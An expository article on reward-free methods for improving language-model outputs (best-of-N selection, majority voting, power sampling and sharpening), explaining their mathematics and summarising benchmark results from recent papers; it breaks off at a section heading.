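# Reward-free optimisation of language-model outputs: what is lost and gained without reward models or labelled answers

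## Search, rewards and the meaning of reward-free

Reward-free optimisation of language-model outputs improves what a language model writes by sampling many candidate outputs and keeping, combining or revising the better ones, without an outside source to identify which are better. The same process can also train the model. Optimisation usually has an outside source, such as a test suite for a program, an answer key for an exam question, or a second model trained on people's preferences to score outputs. These aids cost money, and many tasks lack them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creative writing and open-ended questions, where several answers may be good and no exact check exists. Reward-free optimisation relies instead on the model itself, whose behaviour carries some information about which of its outputs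 are good.

### A language model as a probability distribution

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Multiplying these gives a probability for a whole output. If x is the prompt and y consists of the tokens y1, y2 and so on up to yT, then

p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × … × p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1).

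Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that drawing one token at a time from the factors on the right is equivalent to drawing a complete output from the distribution on the left. A complete output, including any reasoning before the final answer, is called a trajectory. Many trajectories can end in the same answer, and the probability of the answer is the sum of their probabilities, so a model can strongly favour an answer even though each trajectory leading to it is very unlikely.

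Users already adjust this distribution in small ways. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists the common ones: a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. These methods all act on one token at a time, whereas search compares larger pieces of text, often whole outputs.

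### How search uses the distribution

Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a question in one draw out of five. A single sample then fails 80% of the time, but sixteen independent samples contain at least one right answer about 97% of the time. The measure of this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a question on which a single draw is correct with probability p, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers seldom know p, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute

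1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. The estimate assumes independent draws from the model for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because people sometimes apply the formula to other things, such as the separate test cases of one program.

Computing pass@k requires an answer key, so the search itself cannot use it, but researchers can use it to measure how much a search could gain by selecting well. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, sampled 64 programs per problem from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The average sample solved 30.8% of the problems. A perfect selector would have solved 48.9%, the share of problems with at least one correct program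 among the 64. Their selector, which had no access to the correct outputs, solved 41.2%.

The simplest selector is best-of-N, which draws N outputs, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, define it for any sampling method and any scoring function, and note that the compute it needs usually grows only in proportion to N. Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common final answer without scoring individual outputs.

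Tree search guides an output before it is finished. In the survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, each node of the tree is typically a partial piece of reasoning and each branch is a possible next step. The popular variant, Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly picks a node that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, extends it, evaluates the result and passes that evaluation back to the steps that led there. A bad early step then ruins one branch instead of the whole attempt. Repeated revision can also be described as tree search, with complete solutions as the nodes and rewrites as the branches. The model drafts an answer, criticises it, writes a new version and keeps the change if the score improves.

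These methods leave the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged, so their benefit ends once the question is answered. The developer can make the benefit last by adjusting the weights so that high-scoring trajectories become more probable, which improves answers to later prompts without a search. Launer and colleagues did this with the programs that won their vote. Afterwards, a single sample solved up to 36.9% of the problems on average, compared with 30.8% before. This is a good part of what the model had achieved before this training by voting over 64 samples. They interpret the result as search moved into the weights.

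### External rewards and the KL-regularised optimum

All of these procedures need a way to compare candidates. An external reward is a score that comes from outside the model being optimised, and it has three common forms. A labelled answer is a known correct answer to the question, and an output is scored by whether it matches. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer without necessarily having one of its own. For example, a test suite runs a program, and a proof checker such as Lean checks each step of a formal proof. A reward model is a separate model, usually trained on human judgements about which of two outputs is better, that outputs a number for any prompt and answer. Welleck and colleagues also use "verifier" for a trained model that predicts whether an answer is correct, but such a model can be wrong in the ways a reward model can, so it belongs with the reward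 models.

Training against a reward r usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. Write p for the old distribution over outputs and q for the new one. The training objective is to maximise

(average of r under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they part. The best possible q has a closed form:

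q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the right-hand side t, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ t). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when q equals t. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this solution back to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and observes that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

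β is the price of departing from the old model. At a high price the new distribution hardly moves, whatever the rewards; at a price near zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring outputs that the old model could produce at all. Take an answer that the old model gives 40% of the time, with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for every other. With β = 10 its share rises to about 42%, with β = 1 to 64% and with β = 0.5 to 83%. (Some authors turn the symbol upside down: in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) a large β means more reward and less restraint.)

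Because the formula multiplies old probabilities, an output that the old model could never produce keeps a probability of zero. The quality of the result also depends on r. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty is there partly to keep the model near the region where the reward model was trained, because pushing further risks over-optimisation, in which the score rises while quality falls.

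The exact optimum can't be computed in practice because Z sums over every possible output. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a variant of best-of-N with a randomly chosen N comes very close to it. Ordinary best-of-N also stays near the old model, with a divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this bound to compare best-of-N with training. Increasing N from 16 to 1,000 raises the bound only from about 1.8 to about 5.9.

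### What counts as reward-free

A search is reward-free if it uses no trained reward model, external verifier or labelled answers while it runs. It may still use self-generated signals, which are scores or comparisons computed only from the model's own probabilities, samples, verdicts or records.

A practical test of whether a method is reward-free is whether one could compute its score from the model and the prompt alone, even for a question whose answer nobody knows. An answer key fails this test because no key exists for such a question. A reward model can score any output, but it also fails because it is another model with other training data.

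A "reward-free" algorithm can therefore still contain a reward. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on unlabelled test questions, computes its reward from the model's own samples, giving 1 to every sample that matches the majority answer and 0 to the rest. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, put this reward into the formula above and obtain the arithmetic of the 40% example. More generally, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) keeps the penalised objective but replaces r with a signal from the model's internal state. He and colleagues call such rewards intrinsic, as opposed to external, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) draws a similar distinction between internal feedback and verifiable rewards.

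"Reward-free" has other meanings in the literature. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) apply it to direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of outputs that people have ranked. Those rankings are external judgements, so the method does not count as reward-free here. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent explores an environment without rewards and receives the reward function afterwards, which is a different problem. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) comes closest to the sense used here, because its software agents rewrite their own code without benchmark scores to guide them.

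### Borderline cases

Running code is the most awkward case because the interpreter is not part of the model. Whether the search is reward-free depends on what determines which output is right. A test suite with correct expected outputs is a verifier, so a search that uses one is not reward-free. Launer and colleagues instead ran all the candidate programs on the same inputs, without the correct outputs, and chose the program whose results most often matched those of the others. This is a vote among the programs, and the interpreter only computes the results being compared. In their survey, Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish using a tool during reasoning from using a reward that depends on what the tool returns.

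The distinction between internal and external signals is not always sharp. Launer and colleagues used a little outside evidence when they discarded programs that crashed. They also took their test inputs from the benchmark, though they note that a language model can supply inputs too. *Semantic Voting* (2026) uses inputs that the model generates. It also describes CodeT, in which the model writes its own test cases, so passing them shows only agreement with the model's guesses. A method that uses no human labels can still rely on an external signal. Absolute Zero, as described by He and colleagues, trains on programming tasks with no human-written problems or solutions. They rightly class it as external, because running the code determines which answers are correct.

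A separate judge model trained on human preferences is in effect a reward model. If the model being optimised grades its own outputs, its verdicts are self-generated. Systems that train their grading ability during optimisation fall between these two cases. Yang and colleagues' survey treats them as boundary cases because many still start from supervised examples or human-written grading formats. A reasonable rule is to count human judgements that enter during the search as external, and earlier ones as part of the model the search started from.

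The use of labels is easiest to overlook in the choice of settings. A method may use no labels while its designers pick the temperature, the number of samples or the stopping point by checking accuracy on a labelled development set. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), a study of small neural networks, used clean labels to rank 16 label-free rules, and acknowledges that the selection was therefore not label-free. Launer and colleagues ran no sweep over settings, but they stopped training when performance on a validation set levelled off, which presumably requires known answers. Yang and colleagues were stricter with SelfSearch. They refined their prompts by reading the agents' work in pilot runs, never by benchmark score, and then evaluated the last agent of each line instead of the best one. Tuning with labels does not make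 the search itself reward-based, but it can inflate the reported gain, most of all when accuracy rises and later falls, because the result then depends on when the search stops.

The hardest case is the instruction-tuned model, which has already been trained to follow requests, usually with human feedback. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) models it as a pretrained model optimised for a reward that includes correctness, helpfulness and human preferences. By the formula above, its log-probability for an output is then the pretrained model's log-probability plus r/β, minus a constant, so ranking outputs by its probabilities partly means ranking them by that earlier reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) starts from the related fact that every language model defines an implicit reward model through its log-probabilities.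 Under the definition, a search on an instruction-tuned model is still reward-free because no new feedback enters, but its success may owe a good deal to the earlier feedback. Gains on a model with only pretraining are better evidence that the signal works without such feedback. Karan and Du tested their sampler on both kinds of model.

### The self-generated signals

Five kinds of signal meet the definition. Likelihood and confidence are calculated from the model's probabilities, either for a whole output or for each token; power sampling, for example, draws whole outputs in proportion to their probability raised to a power greater than one. Agreement is the extent to which independent samples reach the same answer or, if they are programs, behave the same way. Self-judgement is the grade, comparison or critique the model gives when prompted to assess its own output. Coherence measures how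 well the proposed labels for a whole set of questions fit together, for instance how well the model can predict each label from the others. Records of past work are logs of what an agent tried, which tools failed and what it changed, and they guide the next revision without scoring it.

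## Favouring what the model already finds likely

The most direct self-generated signal is the probability that a model gives to its own output. Sharpening uses this signal to move probability towards outputs the model already favours. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define it broadly, as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, their name for a self-generated signal. Their theory concentrates on the simplest such score, the log-probability of the complete response:

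r(x, y) = log p(y | x).

Huang and colleagues argue that the gain from favouring likely responses is computational, since a model cannot learn new facts by consulting itself. A model's most likely response can be good and still appear rarely, because there are so many alternatives. Finding that response is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows an efficient general method, but calculating the probability of a given response is quick. Sharpening exploits this difference. The theory assumes that likely responses tend to be good, and only experiments can show where that holds.

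The reward has a simple effect in the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. Since exp(log p / β) equals p^(1/β), the best new distribution is

q(y | x) = p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x).

Training on log-probability therefore amounts to raising every output's probability to a power and rescaling. A penalty of β = 1 gives a power of 2, and β = 1/3 gives a power of 4.

### How coverage sets the cost

Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on all but a small fraction ε of prompts, it gives nearly all its probability to the base model's most likely response, y*. In practice, anything over 50% is enough, because greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, is then certain to produce y*.

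The cost of getting there depends on how often the base model already produces y*. They measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y*(x) | x).

If the base model gives its best response a probability of 1 in 20 on every prompt, C is 20, which is also the average number of draws needed to see that response once. Because C averages the reciprocals of these probabilities, a few prompts with very low probabilities can dominate it. If the probability is 1 in 10 on nine prompts out of ten and 1 in 10,000 on the tenth, C is about 1,000.

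Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed by any method that only draws responses and looks up their probabilities. For the hardest class of models, this number must grow at least in proportion to C/ε², ignoring logarithmic terms and a factor for the size of the class. In the worst case, C is as large as the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with their length.

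They give two reasons to expect less trouble in practice. First, a looser version of the theory also counts near-best responses, which makes coverage easier. Second, in their experiments most models answered most questions correctly at least once in 50 draws. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because C concerns the single most likely trajectory, and a model can easily find a correct answer while almost never writing that exact sequence of several hundred tokens.

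### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

The theory covers two ways of training the sharpened model. The fine-tuning version uses best-of-N, training the model to imitate whichever of N responses has the highest log-probability. With N of the order of C/ε, the total number of samples it needs matches the lower bound apart from minor factors. A variant that draws more samples for the prompts that need them reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

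The reinforcement-learning version maximises the log-probability reward minus the KL penalty, and in its basic form it needs only two responses per prompt. It also needs a margin, with the most likely response at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other, and the number of samples grows as 1/γ². When the top two responses have almost equal probability, their rewards are almost equal too, so training must become extremely precise to separate them. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it depends only on which response ranks higher, however small the difference.

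In return, reinforcement learning can explore. Huang and colleagues analyse an algorithm that adds a bonus for trying responses about which the data so far reveal little. The number of samples it needs depends on the complexity of the model class instead of on C. For a simple class with d parameters, this number grows polynomially in d, while fine-tuning can need exponentially many samples in d. They describe this example as stylised, and it gives no comparable bound for an actual language model. The analysis also still requires the margin condition.

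Their experiments test the assumption that likely responses are good. They apply the same best-of-N selection to seven models and six tasks, with up to 50 responses per question. Selection beat a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and task. For each model, it also beat greedy decoding on at least one task, but not on all of them. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 responses.

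In some cases accuracy fell as N grew. One cause was a weak model whose probabilities correlated poorly with correctness. Another was that, on school arithmetic questions, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gave higher probability to short responses, so the selection favoured answers that skipped the working. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens generally gave larger gains.

Fine-tuning on the selected responses then built some of the benefit into the model's weights. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose over greedy decoding by about 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, 12% on a logic task and 2% on school arithmetic. However, Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, so the choice of when to stop probably depended partly on the known answers.

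### Power sampling step by step

Karan and Du aim for the same kind of distribution without any training. Their target is

q(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z(x), with α greater than 1.

With α = 2, an output that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. Z is again impossible to compute, so they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from statistical physics that needs only the ratio of two probabilities. It works as follows:

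1. The model extends its text by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
3. It compares the old text y with the new text y′ and accepts the new one with probability min(1, A), where A = [p(y′)^α / p(y)^α] × [g(y | y′) / g(y′ | y)].
4. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block, and it stops when the output ends.

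Here g(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current text is y. The first ratio in A favours likely texts, and Z cancels out of it. The second ratio corrects for the model proposing some texts more often than others. If the proposals come from the unmodified model, the two ratios combine into (p(y′) / p(y))^(α − 1). With α = 4, the sampler always accepts a more likely rewrite, and accepts one that is half as likely with probability 1/8. Given enough attempts, the texts it produces follow the target distribution exactly. Karan and Du instead draw their proposals at a temperature of 1/α, which worked better on reasoning tasks.

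Every decision to accept or reject uses the model's own probabilities, so the search is reward-free. Choosing α, however, required labelled answers, because several values were compared by their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy was highest at α = 4 and changed little for values above 2.

### Why a low temperature does something else

Lowering the temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time, rescaling after each. Power sampling rescales only once, over complete outputs. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token outputs. In a version of their example with probabilities that add up to one, the model writes "ab" with probability 0.45, "ba" with 0.275 and "bb" with 0.275, and never writes "aa".

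With α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each complete output and then adds the squares for outputs that share a first token. The weight is 0.45² = 0.2025 for "a" and 0.275² + 0.275² ≈ 0.151 for "b", so power sampling starts with "a" 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then squares the sums. The model originally starts with "b" 55% of the time, so the weight is 0.55² = 0.3025 for "b" and 0.45² = 0.2025 for "a". The share of "a" falls from 45% to 40%, even though "ab" is the most likely complete output.

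In general, a low temperature favours tokens with many continuations, even when each is unlikely, whereas power sampling favours tokens that lead to at least one very likely continuation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for each possible next token, the power distribution equals the low-temperature weight multiplied by a look-ahead factor, which is the sum of the powered probabilities of everything that could follow. The two methods agree at the last token because nothing follows it.

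In their example, a model must either plan or guess. It guesses 60% of the time and is right in 55% of those cases; it plans 40% of the time and is right in 95%. Its overall accuracy is 71%. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 makes it guess 83.5% of the time, because guessing is the more common first step, and accuracy rises only to 74%. Power sampling with α = 4 makes it plan 55% of the time, and accuracy rises to 86%. Power sampling favours planning here because planning has the more predictable outcome. If guessing had almost always led to the same wrong answer, power sampling would have favoured guessing.

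### Results and their price

Karan and Du compared their sampler with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. For GRPO, they used versions of the models trained with other researchers' recipe on mathematics problems with known answers. The comparison also included HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems outside that training. The scores are percentages, based on one final answer per question.

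| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25.2 points, to within four points of the score from reward-based training. A low temperature alone provides 19.4 of those points without extra computation. The look-ahead that distinguishes power sampling adds the other 5.8.

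Gaining those points takes a lot of computation. Each attempt rewrites on average half of the text so far, so the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the output's length. For the average MATH500 output of 679 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. By the same formula, an output of 7,000 tokens would require about 90 times as many, unless the blocks were also made longer. Making fewer attempts avoids much of this computation. Two attempts per block add three to four points over none, and going from two to ten adds at most about three to four more.

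The most striking result is power sampling's lead of almost 60 points over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5, but much of that lead is due to GRPO's poor score. GRPO training lowered the base model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, and barely improved the model on the mathematics it was trained for. Low-temperature sampling, which scored 58.5%, is a better comparison, and power sampling beats it by about 15 points.

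Some base scores on HumanEval also look too low. Karan and Du report 32.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, measured 64.0% for ordinary sampling from the same model and 76.2% for the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. The gap between the two base scores presumably comes from the prompt or the way the code is extracted, which suggests that part of the apparent gain came from writing answers in the expected format.

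Karan and Du also tested power sampling on AlpacaEval 2.0, which includes open-ended requests such as writing film reviews. GPT-4-turbo judges the answers by comparing them with its own. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 8.59, compared with 7.62 for GRPO. For Phi-3.5, sampling at a low temperature did slightly better than power sampling. Likelihood therefore seems to be somewhat informative about quality on open-ended tasks, but the gains are small and were measured with only one judge model.

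Power sampling has an advantage over GRPO when a user wants several attempts. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k. GRPO's samples clustered more tightly around the outputs most likely under the base model. This raises the question of whether reward-based training also does no more than sharpen the base model's distribution, which a later section considers.

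### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor directly. At each step, their method takes the eight most promising candidates, generates eight trial continuations of each, and uses the probabilities of those continuations to reweight the candidates. Dividing one estimate by another biases the result. They reduce this bias with the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with each sample left out in turn. Without the jackknife, scores fell by 4.3% on average. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 75.8% and took 0.22 minutes per question, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings.

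Azizi and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many candidates in parallel, gives each a weight, and periodically copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. They prove that sampling at temperature 1/α is the best way to propose tokens, because the weights then don't depend on which token the model draws. The weights still depend on the path taken, and candidates that pass through uncertain stretches of text lose weight. The method raises the power gradually from 1 to its final value to keep a few candidates from dominating early.

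On the two Qwen2.5 models, this took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH500, against 18 to 28 times for Metropolis–Hastings, with similar or slightly better accuracy. Processing the candidates in parallel shortens the wait, but the computer still has to process every one.

In Ji and colleagues' results, majority voting over 16 ordinary samples scored 78.9% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, above both versions of power sampling and slightly above GRPO. Voting uses almost twice as many tokens as the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, but it is simpler and runs in parallel. With the same model, power sampling beat voting on graduate-level science questions, but whether it did so on programming depended on the sampler.

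### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of these methods samples from the power distribution at a realistic compute budget. The log-probabilities of competing blocks of text commonly differ by tens of units, and a difference of only 10 means that one text is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. With α = 4, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler therefore accepts almost every proposal that is more likely than the current text and rejects almost all others, so it moves to a likely text and stays there.

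Sequential Monte Carlo has a similar problem. In a test with 64 candidates, nearly all the weight was on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. Varying α hardly changed the likelihood of the outputs, though it would have done so if the sampler had reached its target.

If the samplers only pick likely texts, a simpler way of picking them should do as well. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Talwar and colleagues measured 39.0% for ordinary sampling, 63.1% for low-temperature sampling and 70.6% for sequential Monte Carlo. Best-of-N over 16 low-temperature samples scored 67.2% when ranked by average log-probability per token, but 62.6% when ranked by total log-probability, no better than a single low-temperature sample. A version that kept and duplicated the four most likely partial answers every 64 tokens scored 70.0%.

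Best-of-N recovers most of the gain over the base model, but a low temperature alone already provides most of that gain. To match the last few points, the selector has to act while the text is being generated, which makes it closely resemble sequential Monte Carlo without the random weights. The claim that the power distribution itself is unnecessary still holds, because the modified selector is not designed to follow it.

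Talwar and colleagues then asked what would happen if a method did reach the target. They fine-tuned models to match the power distribution, using the log-probability reward and the KL penalty. This lets them measure progress towards the target during training, which the samplers do not allow. The results depended heavily on the model:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the best scores of any method, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on graduate-level science questions, against 75.4% and 35.1% at a low temperature.
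- Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached 43.6% on MATH500, below the 46.6% of sequential Monte Carlo.
- The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short outputs, and they report no score for it.

The collapse follows from the definition of the target. Each additional token multiplies an output's probability by at most one, so a single short output tends to be more likely than a single long one. Ordinary samples are still usually long because there are many long outputs and their small probabilities add up. Power sampling raises each probability to a power before adding, which removes much of the advantage long outputs get from being numerous. The approximate samplers avoid the collapse because they don't get close enough to the target. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 showed a milder form of the same problem by favouring answers that showed no working.

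Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning protects a model from collapse by teaching it how long an answer should be. This fits the earlier observation that an instruction-tuned model's probabilities partly reflect the reward it was trained on. Sharpening those probabilities also strengthens the influence of that reward, so the good result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not show that likelihood learned from text alone is a good target for optimisation. Only the model without instruction tuning collapsed, but three small models are too few to be conclusive.

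Results from their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give some support to mild sharpening. With α = 1.5, pass@k at large k rose above the original model's, so the trained model produced correct solutions that ordinary sampling rarely found. Pass@k fell again with stronger sharpening.

### Sharpening against voting

Sharpening can improve a typical sample and still harm a search that combines several samples. Suppose a question has 57 possible trajectories. Three reach the correct answer, each with probability 10%. One reaches a wrong answer with probability 17%. The remaining 53 have probability 1% each, and all end in different wrong answers. Raising these probabilities to a power and rescaling gives the following shares.

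| Power | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| 2 | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| 3 | 38% | 62% | under 1% |
| 4 | 26% | 74% | under 0.1% |

At power 2 the correct answer gains 17 points, mostly from the scattered wrong answers, but its lead over the strongest wrong answer shrinks from 13 points to less than 2. At power 3 the correct answer still has a larger share than it did without sharpening, so a single sample is more likely to be right. But the strongest wrong answer now has 62% and wins a vote among many samples, which the correct answer would have won without sharpening. Pass@8 does not reveal this, since it rises from 94% to 98%.

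Sharpening switches the vote to the wrong answer because the correct answer's support is split across three trajectories. Sharpening favours the most likely individual trajectory, which here is the wrong one. The vote adds up the probabilities of all trajectories that end in the same answer, so the correct answer depends on the moderate probabilities that sharpening reduces.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. They tested three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on programming, olympiad mathematics and university physics, with eight ordinary samples per question. The unsharpened method weighted all samples equally. The sharpened method weighted each sample by its probability cubed, so that samples drawn from p could be used to estimate results under p⁴. Programming tasks have no short answer to count, so both methods used a graph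 of similarities between programs to find the most typical one.

Sharpening lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, including all six in mathematics and physics. Nemotron-4B's score on olympiad mathematics fell the most, by 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%. The weighted vote over eight samples therefore did worse there than a single ordinary sample, which scored 21.5%. The two improvements, of about 1.4 and 1.8 points, were in programming.

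The probabilities moved much as in the worked example. In a representative setting, the average share of correct trajectories rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from an average lead of 13.2 points over its strongest competitor to an average deficit of 7.2 points.

These results concern weighted votes over ordinary samples, not votes among outputs from a power sampler. With only eight samples and weights this uneven, a single trajectory must often determine the result, so the method is close to best-of-eight by total log-probability and may exaggerate the damage. Yang and colleagues compared weighting with repeated power sampling on 1,118 questions, and the two agreed on 99.6% of them. But their weighted candidates came from a run of sequential Monte Carlo, so the comparison does not show that eight ordinary samples can replace draws from the sharpened distribution.

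They attribute part of the harm to using a fixed power. A power of 4 changes little when the trajectories have similar likelihoods, but it puts almost all the probability on the most likely trajectory when the likelihoods are far apart. For a power α only slightly above 1, the KL divergence from the base model is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-probability, and this variance differs greatly between questions.

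Their fix weights samples by their likelihood rank rather than the likelihood itself, and stops increasing the weight near the top of the ranking. This beat the equal vote in five of the nine combinations, tied in one, and lost by at most about one point in the other three. It removes the danger, but its largest gain was only 1.5 points, which gives little reason to sharpen before voting.

### How much sharpening a question can take

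For a single sample, there is an exact condition for when a higher power helps. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, write P(α) for the probability that an output drawn at power α is correct, and show that

dP/dα = covariance of correctness and log-probability, under the distribution at power α.

When α increases slightly, an output's share changes in proportion to how far its log-probability is above or below the average. Adding up these changes over the correct outputs gives the covariance. When answers are either right or wrong, the covariance equals P(1 − P) times the gap between the average log-probability of correct outputs and that of incorrect ones. More sharpening helps as long as this gap is positive.

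In the worked example, the gap starts positive because most wrong trajectories are much less likely than the correct ones. As the power rises, the scattered wrong answers disappear and the strong wrong answer makes up a growing share of the errors. The gap reaches zero at a power of about 1.9, where the correct share peaks at 47%. At very high powers, the probability concentrates on the single most likely output, whether it is correct or not.

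The best amount of sharpening varies between problems. Xiao and colleagues tried sharpening powers from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One problem reached perfect accuracy at a power of 2, another did best at 16, and several peaked in between. The best single setting, a power of 2, gave an average accuracy 13 percentage points lower than choosing the best power for each problem. The usual setting of 4 was 17 points lower.

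Computing the covariance requires knowing which answers are correct, so a search without labels can't do it. Xiao and colleagues replace correctness with agreement, measured for each sample as the fraction of other samples that give the same answer. Their method raises the power if the samples that agree are also the more likely ones, and lowers it otherwise. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% at a fixed power of 4.

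That comparison favours the adaptive method, which takes a majority vote among its samples at the end, while the fixed-power score is for one output. A fairer baseline is the 78.9% that Ji and colleagues report for a plain majority vote over 16 samples. The adaptive method beats it by 2.5 points, though the experiments may differ in other ways. The adaptive method also uses agreement among samples as a substitute for correctness, so when most samples share a mistake to which the model assigns high probability, the method raises the power and makes the mistake more common.

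### Sharpening answers instead of trajectories

The conflict with voting disappears if the search adds up the support for each answer before it sharpens, because raising the totals to a positive power cannot change which answer is ahead. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*. Three trajectories with a probability of 0.2 each lead to answer A, and one with a probability of 0.4 leads to answer B. Squaring the trajectory probabilities before adding them gives A a weight of 0.12 and B a weight of 0.16, so B wins. Adding first gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and squaring these totals gives 0.36 and 0.16, which increases A's relative lead.

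Their experiments use models already trained extensively in reasoning, and sharpening whole trajectories lowered these models' accuracy on the hardest problems. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competitions, Qwen3-4B scored 59.4% with ordinary sampling, 53.3% at a low temperature and 48.9% with Azizi and colleagues' sampler. With that sampler, Qwen3-8B lost 8 points and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 5. On the easier MATH500, the sampler raised all three models' accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

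Wang and colleagues' method samples 16 reasoning paths with very mild sharpening, estimates the total support for each candidate answer, and sharpens those totals. It raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 55.6% to 77.2%. More than half of this gain did not come from sharpening. When a reasoning path runs out of space, the method makes the model answer anyway, which the ordinary sampling in their comparison did not do. With both kinds of sharpening switched off, it still scored 67.8%. Sharpening only the answers brought the score to the full 77.2%.

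## Agreement and confidence as evidence of a right answer

Majority voting returns the most common final answer among a model's samples. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it to language models in 2022 as self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in their work, voting over 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single chain of reasoning. The usual explanation is that different lines of correct reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

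### The jury theorem and its premises

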